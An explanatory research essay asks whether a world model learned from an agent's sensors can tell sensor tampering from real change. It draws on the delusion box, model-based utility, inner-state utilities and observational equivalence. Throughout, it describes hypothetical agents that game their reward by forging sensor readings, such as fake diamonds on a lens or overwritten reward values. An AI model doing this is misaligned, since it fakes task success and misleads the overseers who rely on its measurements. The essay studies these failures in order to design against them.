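# Can a world model learned from an agent's own sensors tell sensor tampering from real change?

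## What is the difference between valuing the world and valuing sensor readings?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives readings from its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The goals people give agents are mostly about the world, such as delivering a parcel to a doorstep or cleaning a floor. But an agent can't observe the world directly, so it has to compute a score from its sensor readings. If it can alter its sensors, it can raise that score without delivering the parcel.

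One proposed remedy is to define the goal over the state of the world as the agent's learned model represents it. This helps only if the model represents the world separately from the sensor readings. Can a model learn that separation from observations and actions alone? Agent theorists raised the underlying problem in the early 2010s. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from control theory and from causal representation learning, which studies when hidden causes can be recovered from raw observations.

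In *environmental goals*, an article on the forum LessWrong, an agent's task is to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward signal from a human observer, who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. As long as putting a real apricot on the plate is the only effective way to get the button pressed, learning to earn the reward is the same as learning to do the task. An agent that can take a wider range of actions could earn the reward in other ways, such as by putting a television screen in front of the camera. The article describes the problem as how to give the agent a goal about a hidden cause of its sense data instead of about the data.

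### The agent loop

The standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as a loop in discrete time steps. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which is the output of its sensors at that step. The observation map is the function that turns the state into the observation, possibly with some noise. The agent's cameras and cables are physical objects, so their condition is part of the state too. The only information the agent has is its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the full record of its observations and actions up to now.

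Suppose for a moment that the agent knew the transition probabilities and the observation map. It could then use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each state is, given the history. The resulting distribution, written $b_t$, is a belief state, and updating it takes two moves. The agent pushes its previous probabilities forward through the transition rule, summing over every state $s$ the world may have been in, then reweights each candidate $s'$ for the present state by how well it predicts the new observation:

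$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; p(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

A robot that has shut a diamond in a drawer will still give high probability to "diamond in drawer" even though its camera now shows only wood. In a wider sense, a belief state is any summary of the history that is enough to predict future observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. This wider sense includes the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which the network updates with each new input.

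Real agents have to learn the rules. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. In the kind that matters most for this question, an encoder $\phi$ turns the history (or sometimes just the latest observation) into a latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, usually a long list of numbers. A second component predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats the latent state as the model's account of the environment. That account has to include things beyond the current observation, such as the diamond in the drawer.

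Zhu warns against reading $z_t$ as the model's copy of $s_t$. The model constructs the latent state from the agent's own records, so it need not match the state of the world one to one. Good prediction inside the latent space is weak evidence of a match, because an encoder that maps every history to the same constant predicts its own next output perfectly but carries no information. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a good model of the world. The encoder should recover all the information about the state, and predicting forward from an encoded state should give the same result as encoding the state that comes next. The first condition is hard to meet when the state includes the condition of the camera lens as well as the scene in front of it.

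### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what four ideally rational agents would do with complete control over their inputs. The agents were based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI itself is uncomputable.

They split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box applies a function $d_t$ from observations to observations, so the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent chooses $d_t$ as part of each action, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box starts as the identity function, so it leaves observations unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

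Take the reward-seeking agent first. Its reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of the observation, so it can program the box to write a 1 in that slot at every step. It does not know for certain that the box exists. Write $P(DB)$ for the probability it gives to that, and $\bar r$ for the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Per time step, the two options are then worth

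$$v(\text{use}) \;\ge\; P(DB) \cdot 1$$

$$v(\text{abstain}) \;\le\; P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1 \;=\; 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r)$$

The first bound assumes that trying to use the box earns nothing if the box doesn't exist, and the second assumes that abstaining earns perfect reward in every world without a box. Both assumptions favor abstaining, but using the box is still better when $P(DB) > 1/(2 - \bar r)$. This threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. As $P(DB)$ approaches 1, the first bound rises to 1 and the second falls to $\bar r$, so every agent whose honest reward is less than perfect prefers the box once $P(DB)$ is high enough.

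Whether $P(DB)$ gets that high depends on what the agent has learned. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, restating the argument, adds that exploration can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. But his *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) also notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves present them as "statements" and "arguments". The lack of a complete proof hardly matters for the reward-seeker, since the inequality is elementary. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid with one tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward readings with a number near $10^{16}$. The reward dispensers in the software's other experiments give a reward of 100.

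The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. Its goal is to pass a test on its sequence of observations, and its utility halves with each step of delay. If three well-chosen observations would pass the test and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, using the box has higher expected utility whenever $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than one percent. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to emit something predictable. Both agents blind themselves because the forged observations replace the real ones. The reward-seeking agent loses much less information, since it falsifies only its reward and still receives the rest of its real observations.

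The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that does not consistently use the box. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior probability of all environments compatible with the history, so it gains by ruling environments out. Forged observations come from a program the agent wrote itself, so they rule out nothing about the inner environment. If the agent sees only forgeries, every environment that contains a box remains compatible with the history, and $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined prior probability of those environments, whereas real observations can lower it further.

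Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this exemption to cases where the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the real environment remains unpredictable to the agent. Ring and Orseau's agent picks actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, roughly their unpredictability. That is a good way to learn in a world of deterministic programs, but in a world with chance in it, pure static is maximally unpredictable and teaches nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that such entropy-seeking agents get distracted by noise. In *AIXIjs*, a tile next to the starting point that emitted random observations was enough to make two agents of this type stop exploring and watch it incessantly. A third agent, whose utility was the expected change in its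 own beliefs, explored normally. That agent would be the better candidate for staying out of the box, but it values only learning, so nobody can give it other goals.

### Two kinds of utility

The three agents that use the box all have an observation-based utility, which is a goal computed from what the agent observes. Hibbard proposed model-based utility as a solution in 2012. It is a goal computed from the state of the world that the agent's own model infers.

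If an agent's utility depends on its observations, it values a forgery that reproduces the right observations exactly as highly as the real thing, however intelligent it becomes. An agent with a model-based utility values the forgery less, provided that its model infers different states in the two cases. The whole proposal depends on this condition, and to examine it we need to know what counts as a forgery.

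### What counts as sensor tampering

The difference is easy to identify in the delusion box because Ring and Orseau put a boundary between the inner environment and the agent's program. Physical sensors have no such boundary. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) took a step towards realism by making the function that distorts the reward part of the environment's state. The agent now moves an arm instead of handing over a program, and this changes the world so that the reward sensor reports 1 whatever happens.

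Everitt and colleagues give the definition that fits the present question. They write the observation as

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the features of the world that the task is about (along with anything else not in the second term) and $\Theta^O_t$ is a parameter that fixes how observations depend on those features. The parameter can change over time, and the agent's actions can change it. Some changes are harmless. Sensor tampering is an action that pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range of variation the designer intended.

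The paper illustrates the difference with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent's view covers four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add fake objects to the view, which stay there as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without needing to move any real diamonds. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

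Two cases are harder for the definition. When an agent turns its head, the relation between its observations and the diamond changes completely, since the diamond may drop out of view, but this is not tampering. Holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera is tampering, even though the camera still works and the relation between the observation and the *full* state of the world, photograph included, has not changed. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the definition has to refer to the features relevant to the task and not to the full state.

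One proposed test, loosely causal, is to intervene on the task-relevant feature and see whether the observation changes. Removing the diamond behind the photograph leaves the image unchanged, and so does removing it when the head is turned. The test therefore detects a broken link in both cases, but telling which break was allowed requires knowing the range the designer intended.

Whether an action counts as tampering therefore depends on the task. If the task were to hang a photograph where the camera could view it, the same movement would accomplish it. Everitt and colleagues list virtual-reality headsets among their real examples, describing them as devices people build partly to fool their own sense of reward. For a trainee pilot in a simulator, however, the headset is the intended tool.

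Interference with observations can also be defined without reference to the task, but that definition picks out a different fault. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies an AI assistant that can affect what a human observes. An action counts as interference if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if the second can be produced from the first without knowing the state. By this definition, a lens that swaps the images of rocks and diamonds does not interfere, because anyone could swap them back and so no information is lost. A reward function that counts apparent diamonds would still start rewarding rocks. The goal is misdirected by the broken link between observations and the task,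 which is a separate fault from lost information.

Sensor tampering overlaps with related terms. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of any flaw in a reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function's inputs, which is the subject here, from tampering with its code. They add that an agent has less incentive to corrupt the inputs when it relies on the same observations as its reward function, because it would also corrupt its own information, and more incentive when the two receive separate observations.

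Under this definition, a learned world model cannot learn from prediction alone which changes to its camera were permitted. Its training data contain $o_t$ and $a_t$, but do not separate $S_t$ from $\Theta^O_t$, and the intended range exists only in the designer's plans. The model might still learn to represent real changes and sensor tampering separately, so that one part of $z_t$ changes when somebody takes the diamond and another part changes when somebody puts a photograph in front of the lens. A designer could then define the goal using the first part.

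## How was a model-based agent supposed to avoid deluding itself?

In 2012, Hibbard proposed a way to define a goal over a model that the agent has to learn for itself. He illustrates this with his own dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges it from his mental model of the house instead of from what he currently sees and hears. If he watches a film that evening, the images will update his model of a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs.

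### Inferring a model, then scoring its states

The agent begins by picking a model to explain its history $h$. The candidates are programs that take in the agent's actions and produce observations, possibly with some randomness. The agent picks

$$q_0 = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$, given the agent's actions, produces the observations in the history. For example, a program that emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor is a prior that halves with every extra bit of the program's length $|q|$, so a longer program scores higher than a shorter one only if it fits the history well enough to offset its extra length.

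The agent then computes utility from the model. The program $q_0$ has internal states, and many sequences of them may be compatible with the same history. With $z$ for one such sequence, Hibbard's formula (4) gives the utility of the history as

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The term $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ is the score given to the history if the world went through the states in $z$. The term $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ is the probability that it did, given everything the agent has observed and done. The sum is therefore an expected score. If a robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being in the drawer, and the score is 1 when it is there and 0 when it isn't, the utility is 0.9 even while the camera shows only the wooden drawer.

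The history in this formula has to include the agent's actions, because without them the agent can't tell whether an image is evidence of what it shows. An image of a diamond is evidence of a diamond if the camera is working normally, but not if the agent has just taken an action that wrote the image.

$u(h)$ is still a function of the history, so a designer could in principle write the same preferences without mentioning a model. *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about giving AIXI a utility function, proves such an equivalence for AIXI-like agents. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. Using a model is more practical, though, because "the diamond is in the drawer" is a single condition on $z$, while the histories that imply it are far too many to list.

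The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned $q_0$, so the function can't refer to any of that model's variables. Hibbard instead has the designer write the goal as a description, which the agent later matches to some structure in the model, a step called binding. The description could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, so a designer might specify a person by name, address and photographs. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss how it works. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails, or it keeps exploring in case a better model contains a match. Until some time step $M$, the agent follows a separate training utility that makes it learn about its environment, and then it switches to the real goal.

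### A switch that overwrites the sensors

Hibbard's first example is small enough to check by hand. The world consists of three true-or-false variables, which follow these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The only randomness is that at each step, with probability 0.01, $s$ takes the opposite of the value its rule gives. The agent's actions affect none of the three.

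The agent has two sensors, $o$ and $p$, and sets four switches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The sensors work like this:

$$o_t = \text{if } b_t \text{ then } c_t \text{ else } s_t, \qquad p_t = \text{if } b_t \text{ then } d_t \text{ else } v_t$$

The sensors show $s$ and $v$ when $b$ is off, and whatever the agent has put into $c$ and $d$ when $b$ is on, so $b$ is a simple delusion box. Neither sensor ever shows the current value of $r$. Utility is 1 when $a$ equals the variable described as "the environment variable that is not observed" in $o$ or $p$, and 0 otherwise, so in effect the agent has to keep guessing $r$.

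The agent could find out that its sensors and the world are separate things by trying all its switches many times during training. Suppose setting $a$ never changes a reading. Whenever $b$ is on, $o$ equals $c$ and $p$ equals $d$. When $b$ is off, the pair $(o, p)$ usually runs through a cycle of seven values, with 1 for true and 0 for false: 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01. The two sensor variables can't generate this cycle by themselves, because 10 is followed by 00 the first time and by 11 the second. Some further variable must account for the difference.

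The most informative experiment is to interrupt the cycle by turning $b$ on for a few steps and then off again. The readings usually resume at the point the cycle would have reached anyway, so something other than $o$ and $p$ kept advancing while the agent was seeing its own forged readings. The model therefore needs variables behind both sensors, and the shortest rule that covers steps with $b$ on and steps with $b$ off is "if $b$ then $c$, else $s$".

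To check whether any other short rules would work, Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle, apart from a version with the two inputs of the xor swapped. The agent can also work out where the randomness is. As long as $b$ is off, $p$ always repeats what $o$ showed two steps earlier, so the copying rules must be exact and the randomness must be in $s$. Hibbard concludes that after long training the agent very likely learns the true model. He presents this as a "statement" with an "argument", and it is not a theorem because coincidences can happen. For example, the random flips might line up with the times the agent turned on $a$, and then a model that made $s$ depend on $a$ would fit the history better.

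Once the agent has the model, the description binds to $r$, and formula (4) reduces to the probability that the agent's guess is right. An agent that leaves $b$ off can guess perfectly by setting $a$ to the last reading of $o$, because $r_t = s_{t-1}$ and $o$ showed $s_{t-1}$ one step ago. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the accuracy as 0.99, but the example's rules make it 1.) If $b$ was on at the previous step, the agent has to predict $s_{t-1}$ from older readings and will be wrong one time in a hundred. Accuracy falls further as unseen flips add up, to about 96 percent after seven blind steps in a row, about 72 percent after seventy, and 50 percent in the long run. Nothing the agent writes into $c$ and $d$ makes up for this, since the forgeries don't change $r$ and carry no information about it. The agent therefore leaves $b$ off, which is the result in Proposition 3.

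Under some assumptions, Proposition 4 shows that an agent that can reprogram itself also won't swap its utility function for one that is easier to satisfy. The agent judges every possible successor program by its current utility function, and its current policy is already the best by that standard, so no successor can score strictly higher. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment can't read or alter its program. The proposition holds for any utility function, including the reward-seeker's, so an agent with a bad goal would keep it too.

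### When there is nothing to look for

In the second example, the agent values a variable that its sensor does show. Its one sensor, $o$, shows $s$ unless the agent turns on $b$, which overwrites the reading. Every fourth step, $s$ takes a new random value and holds it until the next draw. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of $s$. By Hibbard's count, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its long-run utility is 0.875 per step. If it always kept $b$ on, it would score 0.5 per step.

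That is a good reason not to stay in the delusion box forever, but it is a weaker result than Proposition 3. Since $s$ holds its value between draws, the agent only needs to observe it once after each draw. It could turn $b$ on for the other three steps without losing or gaining anything, so the formula allows either choice.

Hibbard concedes a more general version of this point. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can calculate everything that will happen, so it places no value on further observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic and no agent can predict it perfectly. This reply works for an agent whose goal depends on something that keeps changing in ways it can't foresee. But the world with the four-step draws is stochastic too, and the agent there still has no motive to observe three quarters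 of the time. Observing is useful only if the next reading could improve some later decision. If an agent has locked a diamond in a vault and is nearly certain that it will stay there, further readings may have no value for a long time.

### What the first example supplies in advance

The agent that guesses $r$ learns to distinguish its sensors from the world, which the proposal depends on. But it gets a lot of help, most of which would be missing outside the example.

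The agent controls the delusion box through a dedicated action variable, which always has the same effect and whose every use is recorded in the history. The agent also tries it many times during training. Had it never done so, the shortest program that fit its history would have been "$o$ equals $s$ and $p$ equals $v$", with no mention of $b$, and the agent would have mistaken the first forged reading for a real change in the world. A robot that puts a photograph in front of its camera has no such dedicated action. It uses the same arm movements it uses for everything else, and they affect the camera only when it is holding a photograph.

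It also matters that the agent can fully undo the forgery. It learned that something lay behind its sensors because the cycle resumed when it released the switch. If the first press had permanently broken the sensors, the agent would never have seen the cycle resume. Everitt and colleagues rely on this reversibility when they argue that a reward computed from belief states would work in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where observations start out uncorrupted and the agent can later restore them.

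Then there is the prior in favour of short programs, which does more than tidy up the model. Take the learned rules and replace $r$ everywhere by its opposite, $r^*$. The rules become

$$s_t = \text{not}\,(r^*_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}), \qquad r^*_t = \text{not } s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = \text{not } r^*_{t-1}$$

with the same random flips in $s$. This model gives every sequence of observations exactly the same probability as the original, whatever the agent does, so no amount of data can decide between them. But the description "not observed" now binds to $r^*$. The agent would set $a$ to the wrong value at every step while computing a perfect score for itself. Only the additional negations count against this model, because they make the program longer. That is enough in a toy world built from short rules. It is a lot to ask of a prior when the model is a neural network and the world is a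 kitchen.

Finally, the description fits exactly one variable. In the world with the four-step draws, the sensor doesn't show either of the two variables that make up the counter, so "the environment variable that is not observed" would have two matches. Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match several variables or none, and treats the match as a prior assumption about the environment. He expects that designers of agents for the physical world will be able to make valid assumptions and write flexible descriptions. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. He says he has shown by example that agents can avoid self-delusion, but has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

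### A delusion that drops out of the sum

In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter give a more general argument, a formal version of Hibbard's idea. Their agent takes a single action $a$ and believes that the world will end up in state $s$ with probability $B(s \mid a)$. They assume that the state has two parts. The inner state $\check{s}$ holds the facts about the world, such as the position on a chess board. The delusion $d$ describes the condition of the agent's sensors as a function from the true signal to the reported one.

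They call a utility function inner-state-based if it gives the same value to any two states that differ only in $d$. For such a function, Theorem 22 takes one line:

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} u(\check{s}) \sum_{d} B(\check{s}, d \mid a) = \sum_{\check{s}} u(\check{s})\, B(\check{s} \mid a)$$

Since $u(\check{s})$ doesn't depend on $d$, summing over all possible delusions eliminates $d$ and leaves the total probability of each inner state. The formula therefore values an action as a loss if the agent loses the game and makes its sensors report a win, and as a win if the agent wins but happens to break its sensors.

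It might seem that any utility function over states would have this property. Example 23 is a counterexample. Let $u'$ be the function that generates the true signal, and define

$$u(s) = d(u'(s))$$

This is the signal as the sensors report it, which is a valid function of the state because the condition of the sensors is part of the state. The agent gets the maximum in any state where the sensors report 1 regardless of what is happening, so it will try to bring about such a state. It is therefore still a reward-seeking agent, even though its goal is defined over the world. The example also shows how binding can fail even if the model is completely accurate. A good model of a robot's surroundings includes the robot's camera and what the camera shows, and a careless description of the goal may match those variables instead of the diamond.

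Theorem 25 shows that if changing the delusion never alters the utility of a state by more than $\epsilon$, then the value of an action is within $\epsilon$ of what it would be with undistorted sensors, and the agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deluding itself. Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to build a utility function that meets this condition. The designer writes the state as a long string of bits, applies the same small function to every short stretch of the string, and adds up the results. A delusion box that takes up only a small part of the string can then affect only a few terms of the sum. This assumes that the string is laid out somewhat like the real world and that the designer cares about all parts of the world about equally. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether either assumption is plausible.

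All of this assumes that the state is already divided. Everitt and Hutter do not explain how an agent would learn the division, and they note that a designer would find it hard to tell from an opaque state, such as a neural network's, whether the agent believes it has modified its sensors. That difficulty is one reason they propose a different kind of agent in the main part of the paper.

LessWrong users ran into the same obstacle with a different approach. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* defines utility over the program that the world is running on, together with the agent's actions, and concludes that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading. *Save the princess*, which credits this formulation to Alex Mennen, proves that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers could identify every environment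 in which some action builds a delusion box, and set the utilities accordingly. Doing that is nearly all of the problem, and once it is assumed, the result follows almost immediately.

### Information or indifference

According to a footnote in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Hibbard argued in private communication that his utility functions differ in spirit from inner-state-based ones. Everitt and Hutter replied that a similar argument seems to apply to both. Both views have some merit, because the two arguments give the agent different reasons to leave its sensors alone.

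Everitt and Hutter's agent acts only once. It has no use for anything it learns afterwards, so it has no reason to tamper with its sensors or to protect them. Hibbard's agent acts repeatedly and protects its sensors because it needs their readings for the next step. Both cases occur in his guessing game. On the last step, it makes no difference whether $b$ is on, because the switch doesn't affect $r$ and there are no more guesses to make. On every earlier step, the agent chooses the setting that protects its sensors, because it needs their readings for later guesses.

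The difference shows when tampering is a side effect of something useful. Suppose a robot's shortest route to the diamond would knock over its camera. An indifferent agent would take that route, while an agent that values information would go around unless the detour was worse for it than losing the readings. In the guessing game, one blind step loses the agent a hundredth of a point, so a bonus of two hundredths for pressing $b$ would be enough to make the agent press it once. Everitt and Hutter address indifference when they discuss their own agent. They expect tampering to usually take deliberate effort that the agent could better spend on something else. That seems right for elaborate forgeries but less convincing for a camera that is simply in the way.

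Neither reason helps if the model mistakes a forgery for the real thing. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, grants that his approach requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. In his example, if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. This is true, but the comparison understates the problem. Mistaking the pistol for a hair dryer does harm only if he happens to want dry hair. If an agent's goal is to have diamonds and its model represents a photograph of a diamond as a diamond, then photographs are the easiest diamonds to get, and an agent that searches for the best plan will find them.

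Learning does not necessarily remove errors of this kind either. One commenter on *Save the princess* pointed out that when the world is too complex for an agent to model exactly, it has to use approximations, which it selects for how well they predict its sensory inputs. Those approximations may not be good ones for computing utility. A model that confuses the photograph with the diamond can predict the camera's images well as long as nobody looks behind the photograph.

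## Can the same sensor data come from a changed world and from a changed sensor?

Yes, a camera gives the same image whether someone has put a diamond in front of it or taped a good picture of one to the lens. A learned model can tell the two situations apart only if something the agent observes later would differ between them.

Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all observations under every course of action considered. In symbols, $M$ and $M'$ are equivalent if

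$$P_M(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}) = P_{M'}(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid a_0,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

for every length $n$, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. Every possible history is then exactly as probable under one model as under the other, so more data can't favour either.

A room with one camera shows how this happens. There may be a diamond in the room ($D$), and a picture of a diamond may cover the lens ($T$). The camera's view shows a diamond if $D$ or $T$ is true. At each step the agent can wait, fetch or tape. Fetching puts a diamond in the room with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, while taping always covers the lens with the picture. Both $D$ and $T$ start false, and a fetched diamond stays in the room.

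### A picture that never comes off

Suppose the picture stays on permanently and the agent has no other sensor. The room has four possible states, but a model with only two, "diamond seen" and "not seen", predicts the view as well as one with all four. The table gives the two-state model's probability that the next view will show a diamond.

| Action | View empty now | Diamond in view now |
|---|---|---|
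| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Fetch | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tape | 1 | 1 |

The true model gives the same numbers. An empty view means $D$ and $T$ are both false, so the middle column follows from what the actions do. A diamond in view means at least one of them is true, and since nothing makes either false, the diamond stays in view whatever the agent does. The three states that show a diamond therefore lead to the same future views, so merging them changes no prediction. For example, if the agent fetches twice and then tapes, both models assign a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 to two empty views followed by a diamond.

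An agent with the true model could still infer from its history that this diamond is fake, because the diamond appeared right after the agent taped up the picture. But this inference assumes that taping leaves the room unchanged, and no observation tests that assumption. A model in which taping creates a real diamond predicts the same views. So do four-state models that differ in how often fetching succeeds once the picture is up. The success rate could be 0, 0.6 or 1, and the camera would still show the picture.

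A better summary of the history doesn't help either. In this room, the single bit "diamond seen" is already a belief state by the strict definition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), because every function of the future observations has the same expected value given that bit as given the full history. More generally, Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations pushes its belief state to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation reveals that progress.

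Equivalent models can also have the same number of states. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) constructed two equivalent partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), each with three hidden states. One action resets the model to its first state, another senses whether it is there, and a third, called float, moves it at random. In one model, the probability that floating leads to the first state is 0.5 from the second state and 0 from the third. In the other model, these probabilities are 0 and 0.475. The remaining float probabilities compensate, so that after a reset both models produce the same readings with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. Shaw and colleagues conclude that an agent can still plan for goals defined by observations, but that the ambiguity rules out goals defined by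 specific hidden states.

They also found this kind of error in expectation-maximisation, an ordinary learning method that fits a hidden-state model by alternately estimating the hidden states and the rules. In their experiments, it consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

### A picture that falls off

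Now let the picture fall off with probability 0.1 at each step. The history becomes useful for prediction, because a taped diamond will vanish sooner or later and a real one won't. If the agent tapes first and then fetches, the probability of a real diamond starts at 0.6. If the diamond is still in view after ten steps on which the picture could have fallen, Bayes' rule raises this to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.81$$

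and after thirty such steps it is about 0.97. A model that predicts as well as possible now needs three states: an empty room, a picture only, and a real diamond. It still doesn't need to know whether a picture also covers the real diamond, but that gap is harmless if the goal is to have diamonds.

How much does a model gain by tracking the picture? Suppose that 1% of the steps showing a diamond are due to the picture alone, and that the agent waits on all of them. A model that ignores the cause does best by predicting every time that the diamond will vanish with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A model that knows the cause predicts 0.1 when there is only a picture and 0 when the diamond is real. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, in units called nats. For an event that happens with probability $p$, a model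 that predicts exactly $p$ has an average error of

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Tracking the picture therefore saves

$$H(0.001) - 0.01 \times H(0.1) \approx 0.00791 - 0.00325 \approx 0.0047$$

nats per step with a diamond in view. The real diamonds add nothing to the second term, because a model that knows they will stay makes no error on them.

This is plenty for someone comparing two finished models, because the evidence accumulates. The odds in favour of the tracking model reach a thousand to one after only about 1,500 steps on average. In about fifteen of those steps, only the picture is in view.

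Training a neural network is harder, because the network has to find the distinction while learning everything else. If it predicts images of 64 by 64 pixels, learning about the picture lowers the loss only as much as improving every pixel's prediction by about a millionth of a nat. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in models that learn by reconstructing pixels, where irrelevant detail can dominate the training objective in visually complex scenes. It drops the reconstruction and instead trains latent states to share as much information as possible with features of future observations. That should reduce the influence of irrelevant pixels, but the picture still contributes little information about the next view.

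*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to suppose a model has almost no gradient towards fine distinctions until it has learned the coarse ones. On that view, a network would first learn when a diamond is in view, and only later why. However, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks learned useful intermediate features of tasks such as addition even while their loss barely moved. Many of those features disappeared after the loss dropped, so an early trace of the picture in a network's latent state might not last.

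Networks learn to track hidden states in some settings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from random processes with hidden states, and recovered the correct probabilities of those states from the models' internal activations with a linear function. But tampering may be rare in the agent's data. If 0.01% of the steps showing a diamond came from the picture alone, instead of 1%, the saving would fall about fiftyfold, to 0.00009 nats.

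Predicting further ahead helps, because knowing the cause improves prediction of the next ten views together by about 0.033 nats, seven times as much as it improves prediction of one. The longer horizon is sometimes essential. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), a survey and analysis of such learned summaries, reports that under partial observation a summary good enough to predict one step ahead need not be good enough for several. For example, if the glue always held for exactly ten steps, a summary that only had to predict the next view could leave out the picture until the last moment.

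### An action the agent never tried

Suppose instead that the agent only ever waited and fetched during training. $T$ was then always false, so the data contain nothing about taping. The true model fits these data perfectly, but so do a model in which taping puts a real diamond in the room and a model in which taping does nothing. The three models are equivalent only over the actions the agent took. With the loose picture, a single try at taping would distinguish them. If taping did nothing, the view would stay empty, and if it created a real diamond, the diamond would never vanish, whereas the picture falls off after ten steps on average.

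*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that two environments can produce identical data and still differ in what an untried action would do. It adds that even when the data cover every action, a model can get the actions' effects wrong if the data omit something that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose a person standing in the doorway told the robot to fetch only when a diamond was within easy reach. The logs would show fetching succeed more often than it will when the robot chooses for itself.

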